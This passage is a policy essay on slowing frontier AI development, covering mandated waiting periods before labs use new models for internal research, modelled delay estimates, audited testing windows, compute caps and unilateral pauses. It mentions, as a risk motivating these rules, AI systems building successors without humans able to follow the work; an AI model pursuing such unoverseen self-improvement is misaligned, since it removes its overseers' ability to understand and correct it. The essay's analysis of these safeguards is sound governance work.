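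But we can't infer that OpenAI made a mistake. The curse concerns acts that are harmful overall, and many people would say that ChatGPT has done more good than harm. Altman's argument for letting society adjust gradually could also support the release. And although OpenAI released ChatGPT quickly, it was still holding back GPT-4 to make it safer.

We also cannot tell how much of the restraint came from doubt about safety. Google earned most of its money from advertising in search results, which a chatbot might have replaced. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's leaders had told staff the company had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did, which is mainly caution about Google's reputation.

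Finally, if Google had released LaMDA to the public in 2021, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have begun more than a year earlier. Whether the delay did any good depends on how people used it, and few people outside the companies knew there was anything to prepare for.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

In 2026 the argument moved from releasing models to using them for companies' own research. Amodei proposes that governments make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and that an agency be able to extend the wait. He wants to prevent a chain in which each AI builds the next with no human involved or able to follow the work.

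When a developer waits, AI progress is delayed less than one might expect. Lifland and Gould and Bostock estimated the delay using the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, and measured it to different end points.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
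| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock. Lifland's median for Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is smaller still, at two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A pretraining delay does little because staff can still invent better algorithms, run smaller experiments and train existing models further, and the next large run will benefit from what they learn. A waiting period also lets research continue, but with an older model. Gould and Bostock explain that the resulting delay is short because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

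Some invented numbers show how this works. Say the current model makes researchers twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them 2.2 times as fast. If they have to wait 60 days for the new model, they lose only about five days of progress:

60 × (1 − 2/2.2) ≈ 5.5

If the new model would make researchers four times as fast, they lose 30 days. These losses add up because each model arrives a little later when researchers build it with an older one. A 60-day wait, repeated for every new model, can therefore delay superintelligence by more than 60 days.

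A waiting period therefore slows development most when AI is speeding up research fastest, which is also when a delay is probably most valuable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that people who doubt AI will greatly speed up its own development have less reason to oppose the rule, because they would expect it to cause little delay.

In a rougher calculation, Häggström assumed that Anthropic would release six more generations of Claude before losing the ability to stop it, and that all progress would halt during each 14-day wait. That gives a total delay of 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, even though he was criticizing the plan for delaying progress so little.

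Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waiting periods would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, and on these estimates they are right, since even 126 days is only about a third of a year. But Amodei never claimed that the waiting periods alone would be enough. His September plan also includes common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress across companies in democratic countries.

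The exact figures are uncertain, and Lifland's are medians of wide ranges. His estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent support.

A single assumption can change the forecast more than any of the proposed waits. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the same model to assume that AI will be slow to learn which research results hold up in real use, because that is hard to measure. With no waiting period, this version predicts that AI will surpass top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. When ronbodkin gave this kind of judgement the faster rate of improvement used by the AI Futures Project, the date moved 20 months earlier, to June 2027. That shift is about five times the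 effect of a 60-day wait.

### Making the wait useful

The rules of a waiting period matter as well as its length. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum time for safety testing. A company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for instance to fight a model that was already causing damage.

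The proposal deliberately lets the company keep training while it waits. If the rule also stopped training, the company would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also keep finding better training methods during the pause, so it might make a larger jump when training resumed. Letting training continue gives up some delay in exchange for more information. That seems sensible if the purpose is to find faults, but it is much less adequate if the purpose is to gain a year or two.

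The AI Futures Project suggests stronger rules. One would let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. New models would then probably reach the public before companies used them for research, which would reverse the usual order and give outsiders more warning. Another rule would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

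Lifland, who posts as elifland, compares these two kinds of rule in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). He finds limits on computing power about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. Limits would slow companies immediately, while waiting periods would matter more later. Either rule would have to bind every leading company to prevent a repeat of 2022, when a less cautious competitor went ahead.

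### Lead, ask or stop

Amodei thinks a company can do the most good by leading. He calls this a "race to the top", meaning that the company shows careful practices are possible and makes competitors want to copy them, not that it builds safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and reporters can have a similar effect.

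Amodei admits that this plan has a tension. A company has more influence if it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. A leading company also finds it hard to stop, because it would then lose the influence that was supposed to justify leading. He still rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Many people inside the companies want governments to help. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories warn that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

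The signatories ask for the ability to slow down, but don't commit anybody to doing so. They explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

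The statement may still help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it creates common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. In the race model, teams cut corners when they learn about a rival's capability. Learning about a rival's worries could have the opposite effect, because a company that knows others would also like to slow down has less reason to assume they will launch regardless.

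Häggström thinks none of this is enough. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. He therefore supports what people in the debate call SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". If he is right about the danger, the moral principle is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether one company's stop would delay the disaster by much or only change who causes it.

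Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks American companies should start again, but as slowly as they could without losing. He wants a deal because he thinks many years of slower progress are necessary, and the American lead is far shorter than that.

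Irving defends a similar condition for a single company, which would pause, invite others to follow, and resume training if they didn't. He was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues in his essay *Against SURA* that a company shouldn't stop alone. Irving thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea, in which the company simply gives up its place in the race.

A limited pause is much easier to justify than a permanent one. Suppose a company thinks a pause would do ten times as much good if others joined as it would do harm if nobody did. It should then try the pause if the chance that others will join is above one in 11. But as Irving acknowledges, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had really joined. Rivals might claim to have paused while continuing in private, or slow down for unrelated reasons.

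### Does restraint spread?

Amodei's account of recruitment is first-hand, but he has an obvious interest in the theory and gives no figures. The practices he describes as helping attract staff, such as publishing safety research or accepting outside checks, don't require a company to fall behind its competitors. Their spread is therefore little evidence that competitors would copy a long delay.

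Safety frameworks are the best-documented example. Other companies soon followed Anthropic in adopting them, but Anthropic's example was only one influence, since METR had been promoting the idea to the whole industry and governments were also asking for such documents. Several companies later weakened their promises to pause, which suggests that laxity can spread in the same way.

A more recent test is Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which it made without waiting for competitors. Amodei says the company has begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the industry. OpenAI promised the same access, but its pilot programme appears to offer much less. The companies' promises have therefore been more alike than their actions so far.

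There is even less evidence that one developer's delay leads others to delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but each had suffered incidents of its own and so had its own reason to pause. OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly in 2019, and two computer scientists published their own copy before it had finished. By early December, competitors had had only a few days to respond to Anthropic's latest delay.

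The biologists of 1974 persuaded others to wait, but university laboratories didn't risk losing customers by putting off a few experiments. An AI company asks much more of its competitors when it asks them to stop training.

Restraint could also slow rivals who don't want to slow down. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, China would too, because Chinese companies train on American models' answers and could steal American companies' methods. If American models stopped improving, there would be less to copy. This argument is plausible as long as Chinese companies depend on American ones, but it would weaken as they caught up and did more of their own research. It is also stronger if all the leading American companies slow down, since Chinese companies could otherwise learn from whichever one kept going.

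A company that wants others to follow its example has to let them see it. In 2022 Anthropic kept its first Claude so quiet that OpenAI was reacting to rumours, and it announced its summer 2026 pause only afterwards. If a company announces a pause in advance, says what would end it and lets outsiders confirm that training has stopped, competitors at least know what they would be matching. Researchers could then check whether those competitors changed their own schedules, which would be better evidence than anyone has now.
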